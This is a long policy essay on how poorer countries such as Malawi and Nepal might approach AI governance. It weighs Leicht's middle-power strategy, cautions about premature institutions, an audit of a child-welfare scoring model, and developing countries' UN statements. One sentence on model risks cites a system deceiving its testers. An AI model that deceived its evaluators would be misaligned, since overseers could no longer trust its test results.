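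Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* is more hopeful about pressure. It advises middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI advances, and to use it to ensure that any superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. The plan may work for Japan, but it depends on leverage that Malawi doesn't have.

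### The harm to advocates' reputations

Leicht also thinks trying to constrain American companies does damage. AI safety advocates in the United States have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European rules. They announced that they meant to use foreign laws and treaties to restrain the country, and this made Washington resist even agreements that might have restrained it quietly.

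In their own countries, advocates ask the government to use its influence with Washington for the benefit of the whole world. Some European advocates have been reluctant to support new data centres or European frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race. A minister who wants growth may decide that these advocates are not on the country's side and stop listening to them about anything else.

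Few people in Washington would notice if Malawi called for a treaty on superintelligence, so the American half of this objection hardly applies. Malawi also has little influence to waste. But a poor government still has reason to be careful. Leicht's *Cut Off* (May 2026) observes that the Trump administration links separate issues in negotiations, for instance by threatening to withhold intelligence to win a trade dispute. A country that depends on foreign aid and a few export markets could suffer badly from that kind of bargaining, even if its position on AI influenced no one.

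An advocate's credibility with local officials may also be at greater risk in Malawi. If a foreign charity pays a ministry's only AI adviser, and that adviser talks mostly about a catastrophe that might begin in California, officials may well wonder whose interests the adviser serves. Leicht reports a similar reaction in Europe, where visits from the heads of AI companies made some policymakers more sceptical about AI's progress because they suspected a sales pitch. He concludes that raising awareness takes local work.

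### Preparing for misuse

Leicht thinks advocates should help their governments withstand misuse instead of pressuring American developers. He expects some of the earliest harm in middle powers, where governments are less attentive to AI and rich people are attractive targets for robbery and blackmail. European governments cannot decide which models exist, so those that take the threat seriously have to spend money on defence. Leicht would connect this spending to rearmament in Europe and East Asia, where governments are already looking for defensive technology.

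Automation can make poorer people worth defrauding, which leaves Malawi exposed even though it has neither a rich population nor a rearmament budget. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a fraudster steals $5 from one in every hundred people called, an average of five cents a call. The fraud loses money if each call costs a dollar, but is profitable if each costs a cent. People who keep small sums on their phones could then become targets for the first time.

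The best defensive tools may also arrive late. Anthropic first offered Mythos to a short list of American companies. Leicht expects later models to go first to US security agencies, then to trusted American firms, and to everyone else some months later. Last year's capability does get cheaper, and it may be good enough to answer a farmer's questions in Chichewa. But a bank needs defences that match the tools its attackers have. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), which is about middle powers, siding with a great power does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and cyber defence will take years to catch up. Malawi would presumably wait longer than those countries.

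But some protection costs little and needs no frontier model. When a software maker uses Mythos to repair a flaw, a bank in Kathmandu can protect itself by installing the update, if someone there is responsible for doing so. Phone companies can delay unusually large transfers. A police force can learn to preserve evidence of a cloned voice. So Leicht's advice to prepare for misuse makes sense in Malawi and Nepal, but the work there would be mostly administration and training, with very little new defensive technology.

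### Economic security and national strategy

Leicht's economic argument is about who can tax AI companies. If American software replaces workers in Ohio, the US government can tax the company and support the workers. Poland would find that much harder if the same software replaced workers in Warsaw. *The Race Worth Winning*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper by Leicht and Dean Ball, leaves open how middle powers could support their citizens in these conditions.

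Leicht's main answer is for a country to own something that the AI economy needs, such as chip-making machines, factories that can build robots, or electricity. In a June 2026 interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, he described a possible bargain in which a country offers an American AI company something like a gigawatt of data-centre capacity within one to two years, in return for the same commercial access to new models that American customers get.

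Malawi's power stations have a combined capacity of less than a gigawatt. Nepal has more electricity, but nearly all of it is hydropower, which drops in the dry season, and data centres need power all year. Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to The National's *What the India AI summit taught us* (2026). Malawi therefore cannot follow this part of Leicht's advice, and it is doubtful that Nepal can.

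Leicht partly concedes the point. He writes that low- and middle-income countries have a harder task in many ways. He fears that middle powers will shut out American AI and build an inferior version at home, but he thinks poorer countries are less likely to make this mistake because they usually have no strategic assets to misuse. This seems too quick, since a poor country can still waste scarce money on a national model for prestige. It may also own something whose value it underestimates. Malawi, for example, has deposits of rare earths and graphite, and Leicht's *The Delhi Gap* warns governments against selling assets cheaply before they understand how AI may affect the price.

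The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa's middle-power conundrum* recommends a similar approach for larger African states. It advises most of the continent's regional powers to build "niche superpowers" from particular national strengths and to be more candid about how much influence they have. Malawi might first have to find out which jobs and tax revenues AI could threaten.

Finally, Leicht asks advocates to help governments with national AI strategies, even if this makes those governments less interested in regulating for safety. He thinks this would serve global safety, because countries that fall behind and feel threatened could start wars or use their position in the chip supply chain to try to halt AI development. Neither danger is very plausible for Malawi, which makes no part of the chip supply chain. Advocates who care only about worldwide catastrophe therefore have little reason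 to help with Malawi's strategy, though those who care about Malawians would still want the government to know what it is buying and whom it might harm.

### Oladimeji's reply

*Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, a forum post by a Canadian reader, summarises Leicht's essay and asks what others think of it. The post grew out of an exchange with Anthonio Oladimeji, who works on AI safety in Nigeria and takes part in the work of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

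Oladimeji agrees that national interest is the right way to open the conversation. Talk of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) sounds to Nigerian officials like someone else's problem, but they respond at once to the fear that Nigerian workers and data will create wealth for San Francisco while Nigeria gets the disruption. This is one practitioner's experience, but it supports Leicht on a point for which he had mostly European and American examples.

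Oladimeji disagrees with Leicht about what has to come first, arguing that Nigeria must get into the discussion before it can choose between global governance and national interest. Oladimeji says that Leicht is writing about places like Canada, Britain and the EU, which can change direction because they already have working institutions and technical staff. Nigeria has about 220 million people but, in Oladimeji's account, almost no representation where AI governance decisions happen, because others built the fellowships, think tanks and funding networks without it.

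Leicht's objection still stands if "getting in" means a seat where people decide how to build frontier AI, since he doubts that any outsider with a seat has much influence. But Oladimeji has found a real omission if it means having people who can understand a model's risks, read a contract or draft a policy. Leicht's programme of resilience, economic planning and strategy needs such people at every stage, and he assumes they exist. He does complain that many able people who want to help their home countries end up working on American policy, but in a country like Malawi the shortage begins much earlier, because few people have had any chance to learn the subject.

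Oladimeji also denies that national interest and global safety are separate strategies. An official who understands misuse and failures of human oversight can protect Nigerians and will also have more to contribute at the ITU. The argument is plausible for the official's knowledge, which serves both purposes, but less plausible for their time.

### Where Leicht and early engagement agree

Leicht criticizes development-side work, and much of what he proposes instead amounts to early engagement. He argues that the visible effects of AI will trail so far behind its capabilities that countries that wait for those effects will act far too late.

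Leicht does not dismiss every kind of international preparation. His *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, from March 2025, distinguishes agreements made before advanced AI arrives from those made in reaction to it. He expects the early kind to fail, partly because governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate. By the time a treaty is ready, ministers may be worried about jobs or weapons instead of deepfakes. Agreements can succeed when a shock brings interests together. Britain and the United States signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford to keep building warships and the Americans had little need for more.

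Such moments leave no time to educate anyone. Leicht therefore recommends making governments aware of AI beforehand, especially those with a record as negotiators, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India. He also wants specialists to keep short, practical proposals "in the drawer", written in the language of labour or security policy, so that leaders can adopt one part without accepting the whole. His advice resembles Araujo's argument for priming officials and Kingdon's theory of policy windows. Chatham House thinks the alarm over Mythos has already opened a window for planning a joint international response to an AI crisis.

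Leicht recommends keeping proposals ready for a crisis, but he sees no use in the UN red lines, whose supporters also hope a crisis will make them relevant. This is because the red lines would require Washington to accept foreign limits on American AI, which he thinks no crisis will bring about. A narrow plan for sharing warnings about an attack would require much less. Malawi could use such a plan even if it had no part in writing it.

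Leicht's advice conflicts with early engagement in poorer countries over which countries should come first. He would begin detailed national work in South Korea, Japan and Canada. He wants to help a few influential countries succeed and then spread their example to other liberal democracies. A funder who followed this advice would hire in South Korea long before hiring in a country like Malawi.

### What one specialist could do

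Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up. An example with invented figures shows what the comparison between Washington and a small ministry depends on.

Suppose a policy specialist could spend a year working either in Washington or in a ministry in a lower-resource country. In Washington, she would help draft a law requiring AI companies to report serious accidents. The law would save 20 million people around the world from a severe loss, such as the theft of their savings. But hundreds of others are working on it, and there is only one chance in 10,000 that her work decides whether it passes, so on average she would save 2,000 people from a loss. In the ministry, she would read the contract for software that flags welfare fraud. She would have one chance in five of persuading officials to add a right of appeal, which would save 10,000 people from wrongly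 losing their benefits, so on average she would also save 2,000 people.

| Changed assumption | Average in Washington | Average in the ministry |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Her chance in Washington is 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Her chance in Washington is 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| The law also cuts the risk of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by one percentage point | 10,000 | 2,000 |
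| The same money pays for five advisers in similar ministries | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Nobody knows the chance that one person's work decides the fate of a law, and a tenfold error in that estimate is enough to reverse the answer. Much of the disagreement among funders comes from the fourth row. Funders who think American policy might prevent human extinction will usually choose Washington, even at very long odds, while those who doubt this will consider the welfare contract much more seriously. The last row matters only to funders who are short of money, because lower salaries don't help those who have money but cannot find suitable people.

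*Middle powers in AI governance*, by someone who has worked in a middle power's government, sets out roughly five ways such countries might influence AI governance. Its author is still uncertain whether this work is more effective than the alternatives. The case for engaging countries with less influence than middle powers has to depend more on domestic benefits.

The illustration also assumes that the specialist could do either job, which many people could not. *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?* was written by a Canadian who had struggled to see any way to contribute except by winning a highly competitive job at an American organisation. A civil servant in Kathmandu who speaks Nepali and knows how the finance ministry approves contracts may have almost no chance of influencing Congress, so little is lost in Washington if she stays. An American lawyer who knows the Senate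 well would probably have little use for that knowledge in Kathmandu.

Money is often just as hard to redirect. A philanthropist worried about AI catastrophe can fund work in either Washington or Lilongwe, but an aid agency such as GIZ cannot spend its budget on lobbying the US Congress. If it turned down an AI project in Malawi, the money would more likely go to a clinic, a road or a school, so the project has to be worth more than those.

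## The case for a slow and modest start

Some people support early engagement but think that hasty outreach can leave a country worse prepared than no outreach. Renan Araujo recalled that priming officials had once seemed harmless, but was urging more caution by June 2023. The warnings in Araujo's contribution to *EA Strategy Fortnight* come mostly from experience in Brazil and conversations with organisers elsewhere. Older research on technology and foreign aid offers stronger arguments for caution.

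### How outreach can do harm

Araujo's main worry is that clumsy advocates will discredit the subject. After FTX's collapse and amid other scandals in the effective altruism movement, professors in Brazil, India and Mexico warned newcomers that AI safety was like a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. Some newcomers lost interest. By mid-2023 the subject was easier to raise, but many more groups wanted officials' attention. An official who found the safety advocates amateurish could turn to another group and soon settle on a worse policy.

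Careful preparation may not prevent this. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* observes that US philanthropists fund nearly every safety programme in the region, and that local institutions are wary of appearing to serve someone else's agenda.

But a company selling software to the ministry will not wait for safety advocates to gain experience. If officials quickly settle on whichever adviser they meet first, arriving late could do as much harm as arriving unprepared. The warning is a good reason to keep unprepared people away from ministers, but not to hold back someone who already knows the ministry and the subject.

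Araujo also fears that talk of "catching up" could speed up AI development. Brazilian presidents of both left and right have called environmental protection a luxury for rich countries, and ministers may see AI safety the same way. An advocate might therefore present safety work as a way to close the gap with the leading countries, but the minister might then focus on closing the gap and forget about safety.

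This could matter in India, but Malawi's spending will not noticeably speed up frontier AI. A poorer country is more likely to build something without testing it properly. LatamGPT, an open model that the Chilean centre CENIA coordinates, uses text from across Latin America, including some in indigenous languages. The Brazilian who mapped the region's safety work found no systematic safety evaluations of the model. Ministers also want to catch up whether or not a safety advocate encourages them, so the advocate's silence would not remove the danger.

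Training can also supply AI companies with staff. Araujo has met people from poorer countries who took fellowships abroad because they were worried about AI, and ended up helping companies make their systems more capable. But Araujo suspects that the most talented people would find opportunities abroad anyway. To the extent that this is true, the training did not cause them to leave, but their home country still gained no adviser from it.

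### Small projects before ministers

The modest educational projects that Araujo recommends could start with teaching a small group of colleagues, without much publicity. Newcomers should ask more experienced people for criticism before they have put months into a plan. They should approach powerful decision-makers only after they have built a track record and received good feedback. Araujo thinks that newcomers who start with a think tank or regional policy lobbying are usually making a mistake.

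Mistakes in a small course do little damage, and good students may later introduce their teachers to people with influence. Expert feedback is the weak point. In 2023 many of the most experienced people in AI safety worked in places like Oxford and Berkeley. They could spot a bad argument about AI, but few could have told a newcomer which official in Brasília drafts the rules. A retired civil servant might give better feedback on that kind of question.

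Araujo was less confident about this advice than about the warnings. Public interest in AI might fade before the careful groups were ready, and whoever moved first might set the tone of the debate. Araujo also considered that building the field might do more harm than good by speeding up AI, in which case even small courses should stop. And countries differ so much that the advice might fit few of them.

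The record since then is mixed. Araujo co-founded Condor Camp, which ran short courses for Brazilian students. *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, a Condor Camp funding proposal, reported that 4% of the camp's alumni were in AI safety positions and 23% had done research on the subject. These figures don't show what the students would have done without the camp. Condor Camp has since closed, as has a fellowship in Mexico City. A group in Buenos Aires has done better. It has a couple of hundred members, runs courses and a six-month scholarship, and publishes research. A modest start can therefore lead to something larger, though a programme may close before anyone involved reaches a minister.

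### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, whose dilemma Chesterman applies to AI, gave a more general reason for caution in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what they are while they can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that this rarely happens, because once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

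His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the smog or the lead in petrol. Decades later everyone knew about the problems, but changing the car meant changing many other things that had come to depend on it.

Collingridge thought that people deciding about a new technology often cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone estimate how likely each one is, so he did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. Instead, he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon undo it. Genus and Stirling add that he favoured keeping several technical options available to avoid depending on any one.

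Flexibility costs money, however, and Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much of it to buy. In a hypothetical case, a welfare ministry can either commit to renting software for five years at $1 million a year or pay $1.2 million a year for a contract it can end after any year. The flexible contract costs $1 million more over five years if the software works, but saves $3.8 million if the software proves useless after one year. It is therefore the better choice on average if the chance of failure is above about 21%. But the ministry needs some estimate of that chance, which Collingridge said it could not have.

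Croy answers that people are seldom completely ignorant of a technology's effects. In 1990, people could predict the effects of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car. The welfare ministry can likewise ask other governments what happened when they bought similar software. Nobody can offer it comparable experience of AI systems more capable than today's, so the case for paying extra to keep its options open is stronger for those systems.

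### An AI rule from 2019

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments. It defined an AI system as one that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for a set of "human-defined objectives", as quoted in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*. This definition fits a bank's credit-scoring model well, but it fits programs that clone voices or write essays less well, and millions of people were using essay-writing programs by 2023.

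In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of AI, partly to take account of generative AI. According to Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation*, it removed the reference to human-defined objectives because AI systems can learn new ones. The European Union, which had at first followed the 2019 wording, was still finishing its AI Act and expected to adopt the new version.

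The OECD could correct its wording fairly easily because the text was a recommendation. If a parliament had copied the 2019 definition into a licensing law, a company selling cloned voices could have argued that it needed no licence because its product made no prediction, recommendation or decision. The parliament would have had to pass an amendment to close the gap, perhaps after years of waiting for parliamentary time.

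It was still reasonable for the OECD to act when it did, because the 2019 text gave governments a common starting point and they could correct it easily. Collingridge's argument counts against early rules that are hard to change, and a lower-resource country can find a law especially hard to change if only a few people there know how to draft one.

### Institutions that look finished

A well-written rule also needs people who can enforce it. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) asks why poor countries can reform their institutions for decades and gain so little ability to get things done. Part of the answer is isomorphic mimicry, in which a government body earns support by resembling bodies that achieve results elsewhere instead of achieving results itself. Resemblance is often easier, and donors reward it.

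After violence in the Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, a foreign aid mission paid for a modern courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing and magistrates seldom visited. Mozambique introduced budget laws and an information system that impressed foreign assessors. The country averaged a B on a donor scale for the changes on paper and a C for what officials did in practice. Officials complained that the new system required management skills they did not have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

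Pritchett and colleagues also tried to measure how slowly the ability to govern grows. They took each country's present score, assumed it started from zero at independence, and calculated how long the country would take to reach Singapore's level at the same average pace. The fifteen weakest countries would need 672 years on average, and Nepal would need 177. These figures are more illustrations than forecasts, because a country's pace can change, but they suggest that a plan to create a capable AI regulator in eighteen months is optimistic.

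The other part of their answer is premature load-bearing, or giving an institution tasks before it is strong enough to perform them. The institution may then lose some of the ability it had. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017), by the same scholars, compares how long the law implied a building permit should take with how long firms said it took. Firms waited 58 days on average in countries where the law implied under 200 days, but only 47 where it implied more than 300. Andrews and colleagues infer that when rules demand more than officials can enforce, firms make private deals instead. The survey omits firms that gave up before obtaining a permit, but it is hard to believe that officials were carrying out the stricter laws as written.

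Latin America's AI bills carry a similar risk. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* finds that bills and laws in Brazil, Chile, Peru, Mexico and Colombia all cite the EU's AI Act, and that some copy it word for word. The EU has postponed its own core duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, so a country with fewer inspectors than the EU may soon be trying to enforce rules that the EU was not ready to apply. Copying does not prove that enforcement will fail, and Brazil's drafters held about a dozen public hearings and went well beyond the European text.

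### How a deadline produces an unusable strategy

Sensible people can produce a strategy that nobody can carry out. In a hypothetical project, a donor gives a communications ministry $600,000 and eighteen months to write a national AI strategy. The donor has to report a result before the money runs out, and a signed document is the easiest result to verify. The ministry's two AI specialists are busy, so the donor hires foreign consultants, who have five months to draft the strategy and start from the European ones they know. At the workshops, nobody wants to say that the country should aim lower than its neighbours.

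By month fifteen, the draft strategy contains forty actions, including creating a new regulator and auditing every high-risk system yearly. The finance ministry has taken no part. The cabinet adopts the strategy in month seventeen, the donor reports success, and the consultants leave.

The two specialists then count 200 high-risk systems in the country. If each audit takes ten working days, auditing every system once a year would require about nine full-time auditors, and the budget pays for none. The specialists can audit a few systems properly or approve all 200 on paper. If they approve them on paper, companies will learn to treat AI rules as a formality, and the next regulator will have to change that attitude.

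Real plans can be just as ambitious. In August 2011, a month after independence, South Sudan issued a 413-page development plan. Its goals included "zero tolerance" for corruption, and it was meant to run only until 2013. Andrews and colleagues treat it as a clear case of premature load-bearing. Determining whether African governments carried out their AI strategies would require separate evidence from those countries.

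A deadline can help, since busy officials might otherwise never start, and a reformer can use even a weak strategy to ask for a budget. The donor in the example could have kept the deadline but asked for three actions, each with named staff and funding. Pritchett and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a policy to the available staff is often professionally unattractive because it looks less modern.

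### Starting from a problem

Andrews and colleagues propose an alternative called Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation. Officials begin with a problem they themselves want to solve, try a small change, and adjust it based on the results before trying again. They build the institution as they discover what it has to do.

For instance, a pensions office might find that its matching software stops payments to people who share a name with someone who has died. Staff in one district could try phoning each pensioner before stopping a payment. If many pensioners have no phone, they could ask village officials instead. After several such trials, the office would know which checks work and how many staff they need, and it could write a rule that its staff already know how to follow.

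Donors would have to pay differently for this. Pritchett and colleagues discuss one method, Cash on Delivery aid, in which a donor and a government agree on a target, the government chooses how to reach it, and the donor pays for progress that an outside party has verified. In the pensions case, the donor might pay for each wrongly stopped pension that the office restores within a month. Paying only for restored pensions would tempt officials to stop more of them so that they could restore them, so the donor would also have to track the number stopped.

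This approach has two weaknesses for AI governance. Officials have to notice a problem before they can work on it, and some of the dangers that worry supporters of early engagement have not yet happened anywhere. Small successes may also fail to spread. Pritchett and colleagues themselves complain that local projects seldom change a whole system, and that training individuals may achieve little in an already overstretched organisation. That criticism also applies to Araujo's small courses.

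### Preparing without fixing the rules

The arguments for caution count most heavily against detailed rules and ambitious new agencies, and much less against flexible preparation, which gives officials knowledge and choices without tying them to one forecast. Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, describes some examples of such preparation in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*. A government that can monitor AI capabilities is better placed to spot both threats and useful applications. Planning for a crisis is worthwhile whatever officials think about extreme risks, because a large AI-enabled cyberattack would be damaging. Like Leicht, Whittlestone recommends drafting proposals in advance, including for regulation.

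Whittlestone writes mainly with richer governments in mind, but a small ministry could do a modest version of this. It could train two people to question a supplier, keep a list of the AI systems that public bodies use, and decide whom to call if one of them fails. Those officials would still be useful whenever the government bought software, even if progress in AI stalled, and they could explain a warning from abroad to the cabinet if progress accelerated. A draft law is less reliable preparation because it can become outdated before it is enacted, just as the OECD's definition became outdated after it was published.

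Building even basic expertise takes staff away from other work, and the ministry loses that expertise if they leave without passing it on. Pritchett (2019), in *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing*, warns that adopting laws that require sophisticated skills to implement has hurt countries without those skills. Two better-informed officials seem unlikely to do comparable damage.

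While a government goes slowly on rules, other people can still make decisions that are hard to reverse. A hospital may sign a ten-year contract with a supplier that keeps patient data in its own format. By the time the hospital discovers a fault, its staff may depend on the system and its old records may be unreadable without it. Collingridge would advise acting early here, by insisting on a shorter contract and a usable copy of the data. The ministry could require both without defining artificial intelligence.

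## The case for starting from local priorities

Some people think AI governance in poorer countries should consist mostly of ordinary contract work, such as insisting on a usable copy of patients' data. They agree that officials need to prepare, but they object to outsiders choosing what to prepare for. Foreign funders often arrive with a list of dangers that people in London or San Francisco drew up. Meanwhile, software already influences who gets a loan, a welfare payment or a visit from a social worker in Nairobi or Lima.

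Among the people who make this complaint, researchers and campaigners mostly want someone to check the systems already in use, while governments mostly want electricity, computing power, money and trained people so that they can use more AI.

### What safety bodies test

Liz Orembo, who works for Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). Model risks come from a system's capabilities, such as deceiving its testers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses a system on people. For example, a credit-scoring model may shut informal workers out of borrowing, citizens may be unable to refuse a digital identity programme, or a welfare system may offer no appeal.

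Orembo calls the worries about frontier models legitimate, but she objects that a model can pass every frontier test and still hurt people in a place the testers never considered. She cites the UN scientific panel's preliminary report, which describes machine translations that mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon would not reveal that error, but a nurse who speaks the language would notice it immediately.

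Many safety measures also rely on other institutions to work. Suppose a lender publishes a report admitting that its software wrongly rejects market traders. In some countries, a journalist would write about it, a regulator would investigate, and a court might order compensation. Publishing the report has no effect in countries where none of them can do this.

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for independent checks of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years, and no full audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Yet researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5 per cent (at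 most about $21 million) for oversight.

The government institutes that test advanced AI will not fill this gap, because their mandates cover the capabilities of frontier models and not the effects of systems in use. That may be sensible in Britain, where other bodies can examine welfare software, but in most of the countries that Galdon Clavell and Magaard studied, nobody else examines such software.

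Both of them write for Eticas, which is paid to carry out audits and did several of those counted, so it would gain if funders followed their advice and required more. They may also have missed unpublished audits. But even if the true number were several times higher, most public systems would still have had no independent check.

### A model that scores children

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a child-welfare system in a Latin American country it has promised not to name. The model scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from sources such as the census, school records and criminal records. Every month, local childhood offices in pilot municipalities receive a list that gives priority to the children with the highest scores, roughly the top 5%.

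Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated. Nobody could measure that directly, so the developers tried five substitutes. They chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family, because the model could predict it best. But many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The score therefore measures how closely a child resembles those whom the state has already taken into care.

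The headline measure of the model's performance, the area under the ROC curve, was 0.94. This means that, given one child who entered the programme and one who did not, the model gives the first child the higher score about 94% of the time. Eticas found that, at the cut-off the offices use, the model detected 73% of the children who entered the programme, a rate that cannot be worked out from the 0.94 figure.

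About 3 in every 1,000 children enter the programme. If these rates held for all 3.9 million children, the model would flag 195,000 of them. About 11,700 children would enter the programme, and the model would flag about 8,500 of these and miss about 3,200. Only about one in 23 flagged children would enter the programme.

The children the model misses face the most obvious harm. A social worker who has heard that the model is "94% accurate" may put off visiting a child who is not on the list. Migrant children may be especially easy to miss, since many have no national identification number and so the records contain little about them. The model rated children who were citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, although the auditors thought the foreign children were probably in more danger.

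The system could also harm poor families by repeatedly sending officials back to the same homes. Scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, and a child with a relative who had passed through the protection agency was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk score. This may partly reflect real danger, and a flag may bring a family useful help. A minister deciding whether to keep the system would need to know whether social workers overlook fewer children with the list than without it, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not report this.

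The ministry for social policy could correct much of this. It could tell staff the detection rate and stop scoring 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the developers left out when they trained the model. It could also record migrant status to test whom the model misses. The ministry could take these steps without the consent of a frontier AI company, though it may need help from the foreign academic centre that worked on the model.

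The international institution that funded the system could also act. It prompted the audit and could have made publication a condition of its funding. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone followed the recommendations.

Courts sometimes succeed when ministries do nothing. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society groups challenged a facial-recognition system that the city could legally use only to find fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations revealed searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and in 2022 a judge declared the system unconstitutional.

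The child-welfare case supports Orembo's view that people inside a country can fix serious harms that no frontier test would detect. It also suggests that an adviser who only asks a ministry for its priorities may never hear about the ministry's own failures.

### What governments asked for

At the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The coalition asked for capacity building that goes beyond "isolated training activities" and strengthens universities, regulators and public administrations. It also wanted new voluntary financing, a dialogue that helps governments find practical assistance, and better coordination among UN bodies. It endorsed human oversight and safeguards against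 bias, but added that countries need concrete support to put such principles into practice.

The intergovernmental South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) opens with almost the same words about development. Its seven requests include national control over training data, mandatory technology transfer and money for infrastructure. The last is for developing countries to take a real part in setting safety approaches and evaluation methods, so the South Centre treats AI as both a development issue and a safety issue.

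Orembo reports that in the session on safety, a Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. Costa Rica's science minister observed that when a few places hold most of the AI infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about AI's risks. This concentration could explain why officials know so much more about model capabilities than about welfare software, even if nobody intended it.

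Campaigners wanted more radical changes. Just before the meeting, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) published the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), written by the Forum and the Global South Alliance. The two groups called the emerging AI order illegitimate and demanded an end to "AI extractivism", by which they meant an industry that depends on the South's labour, minerals, land, energy and water but gives its people no say. They wanted rich countries to carry more of the burden, following the climate-treaty principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". They also called for corporate accountability, fairer data rules and publicly owned computing power. A government trying to attract a foreign data centre might welcome the demand for computing power but resist the demand to stop extractive use of land and water.

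*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from the General Assembly's high-level week in September. Nigeria objected most strongly to putting risk first. Its vice-president, Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's speech, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," though he acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war. Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. India defended each country's right to develop its own models. Argentina's president promised to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents and not to regulate in advance.

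Other governments focused on who writes the rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that every state should have had the chance to shape them. South Africa wanted an African stake in rule-making and linked this to the continent's critical minerals. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which supplies much of the world's cobalt, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

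Pakistan took a middle position. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his country took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Suppose the leading countries agreed that only licensed companies could release models above a certain capability. If every licence went to an American or Chinese company, a university in Lahore could lose the open models it relies on and be unable to replace them. Adan had raised much the same worry about agreements to stop AI spreading. Supporters of a slowdown could negotiate over Dar's condition, for example by offering guaranteed access to models below the limit.

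These statements are evidence of what governments ask for in a public setting where they can request money without giving anything up. They don't indicate what a finance minister would cut to pay for AI. None of the governments that Jahangir and Hendrix quote asked for an independent check on its own police or welfare software, so a foreign adviser could follow a government's stated priorities and still leave its citizens unprotected.

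### Electricity, data and skills

Many of the governments' requests rest on the view that money should go first to power lines, internet connections and training. A clinic without reliable power cannot run a diagnostic program, so a safety rule for that program protects none of its patients. According to the ITU, Lacina Koné, the head of Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development, made the point in Geneva that people want better jobs, health, education and public services, not better AI.

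The potential gains from AI for developing countries are uncertain. The World Bank has suggested that AI could give them a century's worth of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates that sub-Saharan Africa could gain about 4% over ten years under the right conditions, or roughly 0.4% a year. Both estimates appear in the same Dunya News report, and a minister should plan very differently depending on which is closer to the truth.

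Governments can put development first without building data centres. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) observes that high public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI industrial policy. He thinks they can still benefit by improving governance and helping businesses use existing AI productively.

The UN scientific panel reached compatible conclusions in its November 2026 brief on capacity building. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel said a country can use existing systems, run or adapt models that anyone can download, or build its own. The choice should depend on the problem, the resources and national priorities, and every route requires data, suitable computing power, skills and working institutions. The panel considered the economy-wide gains from frontier models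 still uncertain. By contrast, programs for specific tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits, according to the UN Innovation Network.

Data was the panel's clearest spending priority. The panel found that data and the rules for managing it are the most reusable but receive the least investment. For example, a country could use one good collection of recorded Chichewa speech for a farmers' advice line, a clinic's translation tool and tests of both, whereas software for diagnosing one crop disease has only that use.

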